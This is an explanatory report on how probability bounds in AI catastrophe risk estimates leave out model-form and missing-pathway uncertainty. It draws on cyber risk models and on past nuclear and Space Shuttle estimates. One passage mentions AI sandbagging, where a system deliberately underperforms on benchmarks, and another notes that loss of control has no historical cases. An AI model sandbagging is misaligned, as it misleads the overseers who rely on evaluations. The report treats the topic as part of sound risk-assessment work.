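# Model-form uncertainty and the limits of probability bounds in AI catastrophe estimates

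## What a probability bound says, and which errors it leaves out

A probability bound is a statement that the chance of some event lies between two numbers. Some analysts of AI risk prefer such a range to a single estimate because most of the quantities behind the estimate are poorly known. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example. Instead of reporting a 40% chance that an AI produces inaccurate information, an evaluator can report a chance between 25% and 50%, which shows how uncertain they are. For catastrophes, the upper end of the range gets most of the attention. A regulator or developer may state the highest annual probability of catastrophe it will accept. The upper bound for a given AI system (the AI with its tools and safeguards) can then be compared with that limit to see whether it is lower.

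To calculate the bound, an analyst needs a risk model, which is a calculation that turns assumptions about AI, people and defences into a probability of harm. An upper bound can be well below the limit and still be wrong, because it holds only if the structure of the risk model is right. This makes it a conditional bound. If there are two routes to disaster and the risk model includes only one, the bound covers only that route, and better data on it will not reveal the other. Doubt about the model's structure is called model-form uncertainty, and there is plenty of it with AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who study catastrophic AI risks disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

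### Randomness, ignorance and a sum of two intervals

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness. The number of serious cyberattacks varies from year to year, and would keep varying however long anyone studied it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance. There may be a definite long-run rate of attacks, but nobody has measured it. Research can reduce ignorance, and it can describe randomness better but generally can't eliminate it.

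The two call for different arithmetic. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, a paper from a 2011 conference, show why with a question that once went out to a mailing list of risk analysts. A quantity A lies somewhere between 2 and 4, and a quantity B somewhere between 3 and 5. What can one say about A + B? Half of those who answered treated every value in each range as equally likely and combined the two ranges by simulation. They got a triangular distribution that runs from 5 to 9 and peaks at 7, with a better than two-thirds chance that the sum falls between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half added the lower ends, added the upper ends, and stopped there:

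[2, 4] + [3, 5] = [5, 9]

Ferson and Siegrist side with the second group, at least for risk analysis. Nothing in the question makes 7 more likely than 5. The first group's peak came from their own assumptions of equal likelihoods and independence.

This matters at the ends of the range. The triangular distribution gives a probability of about one in 80,000 that the sum is below 5.01. That figure would be reassuring in a safety report, but no measurement supports it. Catastrophe estimates involve probabilities of about that size. An analyst who represents ignorance with a convenient distribution can therefore produce a very small probability without any evidence.

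### The probability box

A plain interval has no room for randomness, and most quantities in a risk model involve some of both. The probability box, or p-box, holds the two together. It starts from the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that a quantity comes out at x or less. Drawn on a graph, F climbs from 0 to 1 as x moves to the right. An analyst who knows too little to draw that curve may still be able to draw two others that enclose it:

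F_lower(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_upper(x), for every x

The pair of outer curves is called a p-box, as defined in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Sandia National Laboratories. The basic version allows any distribution whose curve fits between the two to be the true one, without ranking them.

*Imprecise probabilistic models of uncertainty*, from Uncertainty for Engineers, gives an example in which rainfall on a particular day follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm and an unknown mean between 9 and 11 mm. A graph of the probability that rainfall is below each amount has two identical S-shaped curves 2 mm apart, the left one for a mean of 9 and the right one for a mean of 11. A vertical line at 8 mm meets the right-hand curve at 0.001 and the left-hand curve at 0.159, so the chance of less than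 8 mm of rain lies between those two numbers. A horizontal line at 0.5 meets the curves at 9 and 11 mm, so the median lies between those amounts. The slope of the curves shows the randomness of rainfall, while the gap between them shows ignorance of the mean and would close if the mean were known.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a similar approach for high-stakes decisions about AI. It uses risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale of increasingly thorough analyses. At Level 1, the analyst only identifies the worst case. At Level 5, the highest, decision-makers see a family of risk curves, which show the probability of each level of harm and how much confidence the estimates deserve.

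A catastrophe either happens in a given year or does not, so for a single event the p-box reduces to two numbers, a lower and an upper probability. Ferson and Siegrist explain them through betting. If a ticket pays one dollar when the event occurs, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. They would decline to trade at any price between the two.

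Probability bounds analysis is the set of rules for calculating with p-boxes. In the simplest case, with two independent quantities, a program cuts each p-box into thin horizontal slices, perhaps a hundred. Each slice is an interval that carries a small share of the probability. The program pairs every slice of the first p-box with every slice of the second, adds or multiplies the two intervals, much as in the sum above, and gives the result the product of their shares. Stacked up again, the results form the two curves of a new p-box. The program rounds outwards, so rounding can widen the answer but never narrow it. The output then encloses the true distribution whenever the inputs enclose theirs. In many cases, nobody could tighten the output without more information.

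Independence matters even when each probability is a single number. If one event has probability 0.2 and another 0.3, the chance of both is 0.06 only if the events are independent. It is 0.2 if the first never happens without the second, and zero if the two exclude each other. The rules can handle any of these cases, but the analyst has to specify which one applies or accept the whole range from 0 to 0.2.

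Evidence theory, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, reaches lower and upper probabilities by another road. The analyst shares out a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, according to what the evidence can tell apart. Suppose that tests of a safeguard put a weight of 0.6 on "it holds" and 0.1 on "it fails", while the remaining 0.3 stays on "it holds or fails", because some of the tests settled nothing. The Belief that the safeguard holds is the weight that supports the claim outright, 0.6. The Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The probability that the safeguard holds lies between the two, if the weights are right. For a numerical quantity, Ferson and colleagues show, Belief and Plausibility added up from left to right trace the lower and upper curves of a p-box. The two methods therefore share a weakness as well: a possibility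 that nobody put on the list receives no weight. (Rules for combining and discounting evidence come up later, with unlisted pathways.)

### Three places for ignorance to sit

Nuclear engineers classify uncertainty by where it enters the calculation, and their scheme applies to AI with little change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the scheme in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for this kind of risk model.

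Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the inputs, such as how often a pump fails or an operator makes a mistake. Analysts have mature methods for handling it, including putting a p-box on an input.

Model-form uncertainty is doubt about a model's structure, meaning its events, links, equations and assumptions. The NRC calls it model uncertainty and says it arises when several modelling approaches are available and none is clearly more correct. One of its examples is whether a safety system needs one working pump or two in a given accident. The answer changes the logic of the calculation, and more data on how often pumps fail would not provide it.

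Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the risk model does not contain. A plant's analysts may have deliberately left out some, such as earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and the NRC lets them address these gaps with a separate conservative calculation. Other omissions are failure mechanisms that nobody has recognised. The NRC relies on safety margins for these, since analysts cannot do a calculation for a mechanism they have not thought of. The NRC lists completeness as a separate category, but this report counts it as part of model-form uncertainty because a missing pathway is a fault in the model's structure.

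Unrecognised omissions are a larger worry with AI than with a reactor, whose parts engineers can at least list. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's term "radical uncertainty" for a state in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. People cannot assign a probability to an event they have not conceived of.

The NRC concedes that the line between parameters and structure is not sharp, since a small change in the form of an equation can amount to a change in a parameter. Ferson and Siegrist go further and regard classifying uncertainties by source as somewhat dated. They care more about whether an uncertainty is randomness or ignorance, because that determines the arithmetic. They are right about the arithmetic, but someone judging a finished bound against a limit needs to know which uncertainties it includes,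 and classifying by source is more useful for that. In practice, bounds mostly include uncertainty about parameters. *Engineering analysis with probability boxes*, a 2021 review of computing methods by Faes, Daub and colleagues, distinguishes the two kinds in its first pages and then covers only the parametric kind. Ferson and Siegrist hold that bounds analysis can also include some rival model structures, but they complain that engineers almost never state their doubts about a model's form, let alone quantify them.

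### An invented example

From here on, this report uses the following invented case, with invented numbers. Its structure resembles that of real work in the field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework in which analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events with a parameter for each step, and combine the parameters into a risk estimate. Analysts have already built nine cybersecurity risk models this way.

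The invented risk model has a single pathway with three steps.

| Step | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| A capable actor tries to cause a catastrophe in a given year | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Help from the AI system gets the actor past the technical bottleneck | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Defences fail | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The analyst treats the steps as independent events and multiplies the lower ends together, then the upper ends:

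0.01 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁸

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁵

So the annual probability of catastrophe lies between one in 50 million and one in 100,000. Suppose the regulator's limit is one in 10,000 a year. The upper bound is a tenth of that limit, so the AI system passes.

The range looks modest about what its makers know, since its upper end is 500 times its lower end. But all of that width comes from the three inputs. The analyst also took the following for granted, and none of it adds anything to the width:

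- This pathway is the only one.
- A catastrophe needs all three steps. No actor gets past the bottleneck without the AI system, or by way of a target that has no defences.
- The steps are independent, so that an actor with more money and skill is no better than others at getting help from the AI system or at beating the defences.
- There is at most one attempt a year.
- The actor does not study the defences and change plan.
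- The AI system on the last day of the year is as capable as it was on the first.

The first assumption concerns completeness, and the rest concern the form of the risk model. The line between form and parameters can be blurred. For example, an analyst who gave the number of attempts its own range would turn part of the model's structure into an input.

The analyst could have avoided assuming independence by asking for the probability of the second step given that the first has happened, and of the third given the first two. The product of such conditional probabilities is correct however the steps depend on each other. But the people supplying the numbers must then have exactly those cases in mind, which here means defences facing an actor who is both capable and already past the bottleneck. In the example, they judged each step by itself.

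### What the guarantee covers

Write a, b and c for the true probabilities of the three steps, and p for the true annual probability of catastrophe. The calculation establishes this much:

If a lies in [0.01, 0.05], b in [0.001, 0.01] and c in [0.002, 0.02], and if p = a × b × c, then p lies in [2 × 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁵].

Even the condition on the inputs is hard to meet. When Ferson presented the method in 2011, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan objected that the bounds people feed into it are almost always arbitrary. Bounds wide enough to be safe are likely to produce an answer too wide to use, and analysts who set them around the more likely values can no longer claim to have enclosed the truth. Ferson replied that many p-boxes follow directly from data, or from known facts such as a minimum, a maximum and a mean, so the analyst has nothing to choose. If an honest analysis produces bounds too wide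 to use, their width correctly reflects how little anyone knows.

That is a good answer where such facts exist, but for a step like the second one in the example they mostly do not, and an upper end of 0.01 would have to come from somebody's judgement. Ferson and colleagues warn in the Sandia report that people routinely and severely underestimate their own uncertainty, even within their own profession. O'Hagan's objection is therefore stronger against AI estimates than against the engineering problems the method was developed for.

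The structural condition is that p = a × b × c, and the intervals in the table do not test whether it holds. Suppose the analyst missed a second pathway with an annual probability of one in 1,000. Even if all three inputs and the multiplication are correct, the true risk is at least a hundred times the upper bound and ten times the limit. Conversely, if the actor must clear a fourth hurdle that the analyst left out, the true risk may be lower than 2 × 10⁻⁸. When the equation fails, p may still fall inside the range, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it. The factor of ten between the upper bound and the limit does not work as a safety margin against such mistakes, because the analyst never estimated how large they might be.

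## What current AI risk models hold fixed

The structural assumptions in the invented example were easy to list because the risk model had only three steps. Published AI risk models have many more steps, and their assumptions are scattered through method sections, footnotes and lists of limitations, so anyone judging a bound has to collect them first. Three approaches from 2025 and 2026 show what to look for. None yet gives a probability of catastrophe to compare with a limit, but a future bound would probably come from methods like these.

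### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, developed the framework behind the nine cybersecurity risk models mentioned earlier. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps. After choosing scenarios and breaking each one into factors, analysts estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI), ask experts how AI at different benchmark levels would change each factor, and combine the answers. For a cyberattack, the factors combine like this:

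expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The experts suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one an AI can reliably do, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal gang with full access to that AI is to develop a piece of malware. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

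The analysts fit a curve to each expert's answer. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, they use the related PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum a to a maximum b, with a most likely value m and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each curve and puts the values through the equations, many times over. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are. Each run uses a single expert's curves, so that one person's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole calculation.

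However, every run uses the same equations. A million runs would produce a smoother output curve than a thousand, but they would all model the same attack steps connected in the same way.

Some of the most important structural choices concern how steps combine. When an attack needs several steps, Murray and colleagues multiply their probabilities. When any one of several routes is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one works, treating the routes as independent. Analysts who build such diagrams normally add a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens by a route the diagram doesn't show. Murray and colleagues say in two footnotes that they set this term to zero for simplicity and that they have not included every route. The invented example made the same assumption.

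These models handle dependence between steps better than the invented example does, because experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. But they treat the number of attackers as independent of the probability of success, although, as the modelers point out, more people would probably try an attack that works more often. Suppose the experts can't tell whether AI will leave 10 attackers with a 1% chance of success each or draw in 100 attackers with a 10% chance each. If they think the two cases are equally likely, the average is about 5 successful attacks. A simulation that draws the two factors independently gives an average of about 3, because it often pairs many attackers with a low chance of success or few attackers with a high one.

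A more serious dependence arises because benchmark scores may understate what an AI can do. Evaluators may fail to bring out all its abilities, or the AI may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Every factor that relies on a benchmark score would then be too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if analysts represented it explicitly, but their current method treats the scores as accurate.

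### Nine cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware and attacks on infrastructure in between. The steps in each scenario come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. Each step either succeeds or fails, and an attack succeeds only if every step in its scenario does.

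The AI's capability level comes from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), even though phishing depends on it. For steps that involve social engineering, the estimates assume that skill at hacking tasks is some indication of skill at deceiving people.

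Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They were higher still with a hypothetical AI able to do every task in both benchmarks. The increase came mainly from the number of attackers in some scenarios, and from the probability of success or the damage in others.

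In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the best current AI appeared to reduce expected losses. One reason was that the simulated experts predicted AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the high values. This can lower estimated risk even when the best guess stays the same. For example, using invented numbers, a factor with a minimum of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 100 has a PERT mean of about 32. If the maximum drops to 40, the mean falls to about 22.

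In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. Both groups used the same model structure, so this gap does not include any disagreement about which steps an attack needs or which attacks matter.

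Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions because of the limitations they list. Some of their assumptions may overstate the risk, for example that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Others make the risk look lower, such as the assumption that there will be no entirely new kinds of attack. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, which probably understates rare, extreme losses. Nobody has worked out which group of assumptions has the larger effect, so the totals are not reliable upper or lower bounds.

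The output is also unsuitable for a limit on the probability of catastrophe because it is an expected loss. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean losing $1 billion every year or a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion, and the probability of catastrophe is very different in these two cases.

### A network and a list of hazards

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and an arrow from one node to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. Given new evidence about one node, a program updates the probabilities of the others. The SaferAI risk models are technically Bayesian networks too, but they mostly follow one attack from start to finish. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the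 wider situation, including defences.

The worked example is a small network that models phishing. It connects variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. It illustrates the technique and does not estimate overall risk.

Evidence they cite shows how much an estimate can depend on a single node. In an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in automated, AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones. The same researchers found that an AI system could detect 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. An analyst whose network has no node for filtering would put the attacker's chance of success at 54% per email. An analyst who adds a filter of that quality would get 0.54 × 0.0275, or about 1.5%, if the emails that slip through are no more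 persuasive than the rest. The two estimates differ by a factor of 36, although both use good data from the same study.

New evidence changes the probabilities in a Bayesian network but doesn't add missing nodes or arrows, so Jackson and colleagues say that people must regularly review the structure as well as the numbers. They also found no standard method for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities, so analysts still have to judge how test scores relate to real-world success. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. The network can include a filter's effect on an attack, but unless the analyst extends the method, it can't also show that attack leading to a better filter and the better filter leading to a different attack.

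Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), start from the AI system instead of from known attacks. Assessors go through its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how these aspects could combine to cause harm, working forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm. This is the most systematic of the three approaches to finding pathways, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios it produces could be overwhelming. They give its formula for likelihood as:

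P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, each covering orders of magnitude. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they still describe uncertainty within a fixed formula. Taken literally, the formula's middle term doesn't fit a harm that nobody intended, even though, under the framework, assessors should consider hazards from an AI's incompetence as well as its competence. The list of aspects is also fixed in advance, so assessors can easily miss a hazard that belongs to none of them.

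| | Six-step method and nine cyber risk models | Bayesian network for phishing | Hazard-first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Attackers, attempts, step probabilities, damage | Probabilities at each node | Bands for likelihood and severity |
| Pathways | Nine chosen scenarios, with no allowance for others | Those in the diagram | Found by working through a fixed list of aspects |
| Dependence | Each step depends on the one before; the number of attackers does not depend on their success | Only where there is an arrow, and without loops | Each term in the formula depends on the one before |
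| Attackers and defenders | Attackers have full use of the AI; defenders do not respond | Defences are included; repeated reactions do not fit | Assessors consider how adversaries could exploit a hazard |
| Time frame | One year, with a fixed structure | Probabilities change with new evidence; the diagram needs separate review | The formula has no time term |
| From test score to real-world success | Judgement of human or simulated experts, with one benchmark per factor | No standard method | Assessors' judgement, guided by written scales |

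### Uncertain inputs in a fixed chain

Researchers were varying the inputs while keeping the structure before these methods existed. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six conditions that must all hold. He multiplied his probabilities for them and got about 5%. "Dissolving AI Risk", an essay Froolow posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, kept the six conditions but replaced each probability with a range of opinions. Most of the simulated results were low, and the central estimate was below 2%. The essay concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is small.

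A simpler chain shows why this happens. Suppose catastrophe requires six conditions, and each is equally likely to be certain or to have a 20% chance of holding. Each condition then has an average probability of 60%. If the six uncertainties are independent, the average probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The median is only 0.8%, which is the probability when three conditions are certain and three have a 20% chance. A third of the average comes from the one case in 64 in which all six conditions are certain and catastrophe is guaranteed.

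The median implies that the risk is probably below 1%, but someone who has to give a single probability of catastrophe should report the average of 4.7%, which is almost six times the median. Making the inputs uncertain has not reduced the average, since multiplying six probabilities of 60% also gives 4.7%.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If the six conditions are either all certain or all at 20%, the average probability of catastrophe rises from 4.7% to 50%. Complete dependence is an extreme case, but some dependence is likely. For example, someone who is wrong about how hard it is to align AI is likely to be wrong about several conditions at once.

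Researchers also disagree about whether catastrophe depends on a single chain of conditions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022) that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid disaster, and that failure in any one of them could be enough to cause it. If he is right, the calculation should include many routes to catastrophe instead of one route with many conditions. Using wider ranges for Carlsmith's six conditions cannot settle the question, because every simulation is built on the assumption that catastrophe requires all six.

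### Lower bounds and limits

The most common gap in current methods is that they cover only some of the scenarios. Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed this gap at a workshop. In the resulting report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may therefore give, in effect, lower bounds on risk. They consider these estimates useful for comparing safeguards or finding the most important pathways, but less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that an AI system is safe.

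The reason is simple arithmetic. Let p be the total probability of catastrophe and q the probability of a catastrophe by one of the listed pathways. Unlisted pathways can only add to the total, so q ≤ p. If an analysis shows that q lies between a lower end L and an upper end U, then:

L ≤ q ≤ U and q ≤ p, so L ≤ p

L is therefore also a lower bound on the total risk, but U is not an upper bound on it. If L is above the regulator's limit, the AI system fails, and adding more pathways can't change that. If U is below the limit, the regulator knows only that the risk from the listed pathways is acceptable, and the total risk could still exceed the limit.

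Murray and colleagues suggest getting round this by scaling the limit down to fit the scenarios. If the listed scenarios account for half of all the risk, their combined risk should have to stay below half of the limit. But this requires knowing what share of the risk they represent. The researchers' lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations, of which they modelled nine. Those nine are less than 2% of the combinations but may account for a larger share of the risk, since many combinations are implausible or nearly identical. The counts don't show the true share, and the workshop found no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough.

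Narrower studies also leave out other pathways to harm, but the omission is more obvious. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines AI that helps people build self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. It separates attackers' capability from their willingness and from the damage they would do. Focusing on one pathway allows much more detail, and readers are less likely to mistake the result for the total risk from AI than they would be with a set of nine scenarios.

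Coverage is even harder outside cybersecurity because analysts have less to check their lists against. There is no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for biological weapons or for AI systems that escape human control, and loss of control has no historical cases.

The workshop described these estimates as lower bounds because they cover only some of the pathways to harm. But a partial estimate is a lower bound only if the numbers for the listed pathways aren't too high. The cyber risk models show that they can be, for instance when analysts assume that safeguards never work. This makes a failing result less conclusive than it appears from the arithmetic, but it doesn't make a passing result more reliable. The workshop's main proposal was to compare several risk models with different structures, and it also called for better validation and a running record of assumptions.

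### Questions to ask about a bound

Answering these questions makes a bound's structural assumptions explicit. An analyst can answer them while building a risk model, and a reviewer can use them to check a finished one.

- Is the result a probability of catastrophe, and over what period? An expected loss or a risk score can't be compared directly with a limit on probability.
- Is the headline figure a mean, a median or an upper end?
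- Which pathways did the analysts include, how did they choose them, and which did they drop?
- How much probability did they allow for pathways that are not on the list? If there is no term for them, the answer is zero.
- Does harm require every step? Could someone skip a step, partly succeed or try again?
- Which inputs did the analysts treat as independent, and what single mistake could make several of them wrong at once?
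- How many people might try, how often, and would more of them try if attacks became more successful?
- Can attackers and defenders respond to each other during the period?
- Did the analysts assume that the AI system's safeguards work, that they fail, or that they work some of the time?
- Which version of the AI system does the bound cover, with which tools, and does its capability stay the same throughout the period?
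- Who converted test scores into real-world probabilities, and what evidence did they have?
- Would relaxing each assumption raise the result or lower it? If some would raise it and nobody knows by how much, the upper end is not yet an upper bound on the risk.

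## How past risk bounds compared with what happened

Nobody can yet check an estimate of AI catastrophe against events. Other fields have published risk estimates with error ranges for long enough to compare some of them with what happened, and many of the ranges were too narrow. The causes included wrong inputs, wrong assumptions about dependence and missing pathways, and each needs a different remedy.

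### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. It used event trees, which trace an initial fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. By combining the probabilities, the study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5, giving a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

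The NRC then asked an outside group to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but were sure that the range, a factor of 5, was too small. They did not say what factor would be right, and they couldn't tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

Reviewers who thought better of the Reactor Safety Study also doubted its range. Science Applications, Inc., in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. A milder report from the Electric Power Research Institute, described in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), accepted that the bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily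 "greatly" so.

The choice of input distributions was a minor fault among those Lewis and colleagues found. The analysts fitted a log-normal curve to nearly every data set, including some that didn't look log-normal, but the reviewers thought this was unlikely to distort a value by more than a factor of two or three.

The treatment of dependence was much worse. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Each rod had a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all three, the chance is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The analysts had no good way to choose between these two risk models, so they took the geometric mean of the answers:

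√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the published number, and the evidence did not favour either kind of average. Lewis and colleagues would have preferred the analysts to give bounds and carry them through the rest of the calculation, as probability bounds analysis does. If nothing is known about how the rods depend on each other, the chance that all three fail lies between 0 and 10⁻⁴. That interval contains the true probability if the figure for a single rod is right, but its upper end is 100,000 times the published number.

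The reviewers also saw a problem with extending the results to 98 reactors when the analysts had studied only two others in detail. One of those two had an automatic pump shut-off that made the calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown ten times lower. Many of the 98 had no such device in 1975.

The reviewers disagreed about how much accidents the study had missed could add to the risk. Some thought these might multiply the total risk by a small factor at most, partly because nobody had found an important new one in the three years since the study. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that analysts of such a complex machine could be highly confident that the chance of a meltdown was far below what experience alone had established. At the time, reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown.

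Six months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a disturbance in normal operation, continued with a small coolant leak and became serious because operators misread the situation. The 1975 analysts had rightly named disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, but the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to match, as Lewis and colleagues had complained. The analysts had, however, left out the poor control-room instruments that kept operators from seeing what was wrong.

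*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the 1975 prediction with later experience. It counted three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. This rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years is four times the central estimate and just inside the stated range. If the central estimate had been right, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

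Whether the accident rate falls within the predicted range depends on how accidents are counted. The first two happened within 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, which is twice the upper end of the range. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after a single tsunami, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, or one per 3,000 reactor-years, which is also above the range. On the other hand, the 1975 study covered American plants, and Chernobyl's reactor was a very different Soviet design.

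Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three accidents to pathways outside the risk model. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Benjamin and colleagues class Fukushima as a known risk that happened to occur. That classification seems generous, because the 1975 analysts had concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk, and Lewis and colleagues had told the NRC they were not convinced.

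### The Space Shuttle

When the Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA managers thought the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew was one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to one in 100, according to a news story on collectSPACE, a space-history site. Benjamin and colleagues report two other predictions, by the analysts Wiggins and Weatherwax. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

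| Prediction | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Engineers | About 1 in 100 | About 1.4 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |

Two losses are compatible with the figures in the last two rows. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. But their figure is little evidence of how reliable risk models are, because NASA had largely stopped using them. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive, recounts that early risk estimates for the Moon programme were alarmingly high, and that NASA discontinued the analysis to avoid public concern.

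In 2011 NASA recalculated the risk of past flights using what it had learned since. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a version that puts the risk for the first flight at about one in 12. The news story gives one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16. These figures also come from a risk model, and the flights are only a weak check on them. At the news story's odds, NASA would expect to lose 2.6 of the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing no more than one was about a quarter.

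Benjamin and colleagues used the recalculation to estimate how much the missing pathways mattered. Hot gas leaking through a booster seal destroyed Challenger, and a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The researchers gave booster failure and debris strikes the low probabilities that analysts might have assigned if neither accident had happened. This lowered the estimated risk of the first flight from one in 12 to one in 42, a factor of 3.5. Just before the Challenger accident, the factor was about 5.

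Missing or underrated pathways explain only a small part of the managers' error. The increase from one in 100,000 to one in 42 is a factor of more than 2,000, and all of it comes from other risks that the later risk model counts as known. An assessment in 1981 would have had less data and might have given a lower risk than one in 42. Even so, the managers' main mistake was a wrong input, a very small number used in place of an analysis.

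Both fatal pathways were also foreseeable, but NASA gave the evidence too little weight. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, and damage to the heat shielding on at least nine flights before Columbia's last. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents.

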